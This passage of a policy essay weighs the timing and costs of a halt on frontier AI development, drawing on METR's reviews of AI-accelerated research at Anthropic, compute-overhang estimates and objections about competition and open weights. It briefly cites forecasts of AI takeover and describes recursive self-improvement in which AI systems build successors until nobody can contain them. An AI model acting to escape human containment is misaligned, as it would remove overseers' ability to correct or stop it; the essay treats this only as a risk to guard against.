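Waiting also risks missing the right time to halt. AI Futures Project notes that a government may change its mind, or that by the time everybody agrees AI has reached the Automated Coder stage, AI may have passed more dangerous stages. Something similar may already have happened at Anthropic. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's August risk report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for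 automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

Forecasts don't settle when to stop either. Zvi reports that after METR's findings, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and that Daniel Kokotajlo now expects AI research to accelerate explosively in 2027. Zvi takes both possibilities seriously but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much, and says they should also be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal.

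The choice depends on how much more valuable late months are and how likely the leaders are to miss them. Suppose a month just before the threshold is worth v times as much as a month now, and the chance of missing it is q. Waiting is better if

v × (1 − q) > 1

If late months are worth three times as much, waiting is better unless the chance of missing them is above two-thirds. If they are worth only one and a half times as much, that threshold falls to one-third.

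This simple rule leaves out some benefits of starting early. Governments and companies would learn how to run a slowdown, and improving security now could prevent thefts that would otherwise use up the lead later. Some members of the AI Futures Project think pacing aggressively today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. All support trying a moderate version immediately.

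### What a halt costs

A halt shortens the leaders' lead, but perhaps by less than the length of the halt. A three-month halt would shorten it by three months if followers kept their pace, but by only a month and a half if they slowed to half that pace. The government could also let companies speed up again if China was about to overtake them, as AI Futures Project suggests. That works only if officials notice in time, and a government that is always ready to restart the race may not leave enough time for long projects.

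A halt that lasts longer than followers need to catch up may also leave the world's most capable model beyond anyone's control. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the big companies learned to align their models, the takeover threat from open weights would be limited, because closed models stay about six months ahead. A long halt would remove that protection, but the article also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so there is not yet much protection against takeover to lose. Computer security would suffer sooner, because defenders benefit from having stronger models than attackers. Leaders could avoid these losses by resuming before followers caught up, and followers might stop publishing their weights once they were ahead.

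When a halt ends, companies may be able to make up much of the lost ground at once by using the compute they accumulated during it, which AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". A little under half of frontier progress comes from more compute, by Ho and colleagues' figures. If companies kept buying chips as usual during a one-year halt but found no better methods, their first training run afterwards could recover about 7 of the 15 index points they had missed. The halt would then delay later capabilities by six or seven months instead of 12. If their methods had also kept improving at the usual rate, the delay would be little more than the length of that training run.

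Such a jump would be dangerous even if it only took the leaders to where they would have been without the halt. Seven points is nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and there would be no intermediate model to test safety methods on. AI Futures Project worries less about this after a domestic halt, because it expects such a halt to last a year at most. Governments could also raise the limits on training gradually.

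Amodei also proposes a waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period would slow the development of the models that follow the first jump, but it wouldn't make the jump itself smaller.

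Smaller companies fear that a halt would protect the leaders from competition. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report published by WKAR in September, quoted David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. Bellamy puts the institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that competitors might have to sell themselves to a market leader or close.

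Bellamy's fear and the open-weight objection can't both come fully true under the same halt. If his institute remained free to develop up to the frozen level, it would close the gap, and the leaders would lose their technical advantage. They would keep it only if the halt also stopped companies that are still behind. A threshold based on training compute could do this. The Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would stop many weaker developers from making the training runs they need to catch up, while the leaders kept selling their existing models. A halt that restricts followers more firmly therefore lasts longer, but it also favours the leaders more.

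ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to reduce leading companies' revenue, though it thinks the lost business wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected specifically to a "privately coordinated slowdown". Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow development. A law that applied to every company would answer the complaint about private coordination.

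But a law would also give more power to the people who enforce it. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI in his November essay and none about aligning the officials who would control it. AI Futures Project acknowledges that governments could misuse its safety-case regime to punish companies they dislike. It considers compute limits harder to misuse in this way, because they are the same for every company and breaches are easier to prove.

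### Whether followers could automate AI research

One assumption in the argument is that protection ends once anyone can download a model at the frozen level. danielms (2026) disputes this in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. He discloses at the start that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. He thinks the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors until nobody can contain them. He argues that today's open-weight models can't do this because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough, and that developers behind the frontier lack the compute for the necessary experiments and training. He therefore wants to stop frontier development but sees no need to ban open weights.

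He adds that the companies' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones and that the gap is probably widening. His source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. They attribute most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

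The central measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One possible reason is that the index had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

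METR measured Anthropic's pace, not its lead over open-weight models. If Anthropic went from 15 to 30 points a year while followers stayed at 15, the gap would grow by 15 points in a year, but METR's findings don't establish that followers did. METR's findings do show that comparisons of public models miss part of the gap. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's chart to calculate that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points above its best public one between late February and late September. If those points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, a halt that froze internal models would begin with a gap of around 13 points. Followers gaining 15 points a year would need more than ten months to close it.

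METR's findings also give some reason to doubt that a lack of compute would stop followers from accelerating. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. A follower whose model reached the frozen level would have a similar research assistant, though fewer chips to run it on. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That suggests competitors lack knowledge as well as compute, although he may have been thinking of rich American companies.

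A rough calculation shows how much a shortage of compute might slow a follower. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would then improve through its own research at 32% of the leaders' pace before the halt. If AI assistance doubled that, it would improve at 63% of their pace, or 9.5 points a year, and take about 19 months to get 15 points beyond the frozen level. On these assumptions, the follower keeps improving after it matches the frozen model, but slowly enough that the halt continues to protect people from more capable systems.

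The objection would fail if followers obtained much more compute, for example because they rented chips left idle by the halt or because a government concentrated its country's chips in one project. It would also fail if AI systems learned to do research with far fewer experiments. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and it was studying a company with an enormous supply of chips.

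A halt could also come too late. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If the frozen model could already build its own successor with modest computing power, the halt's protection would last only until followers matched that model.

Even if danielms is right about recursive self-improvement, his objection doesn't cover misuse. Someone who wants to break into a company's network only needs to run a good enough model, not train a better one. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. A halt among the leading developers helps against that danger only if it delays the release of those models or gives defenders more time to prepare.
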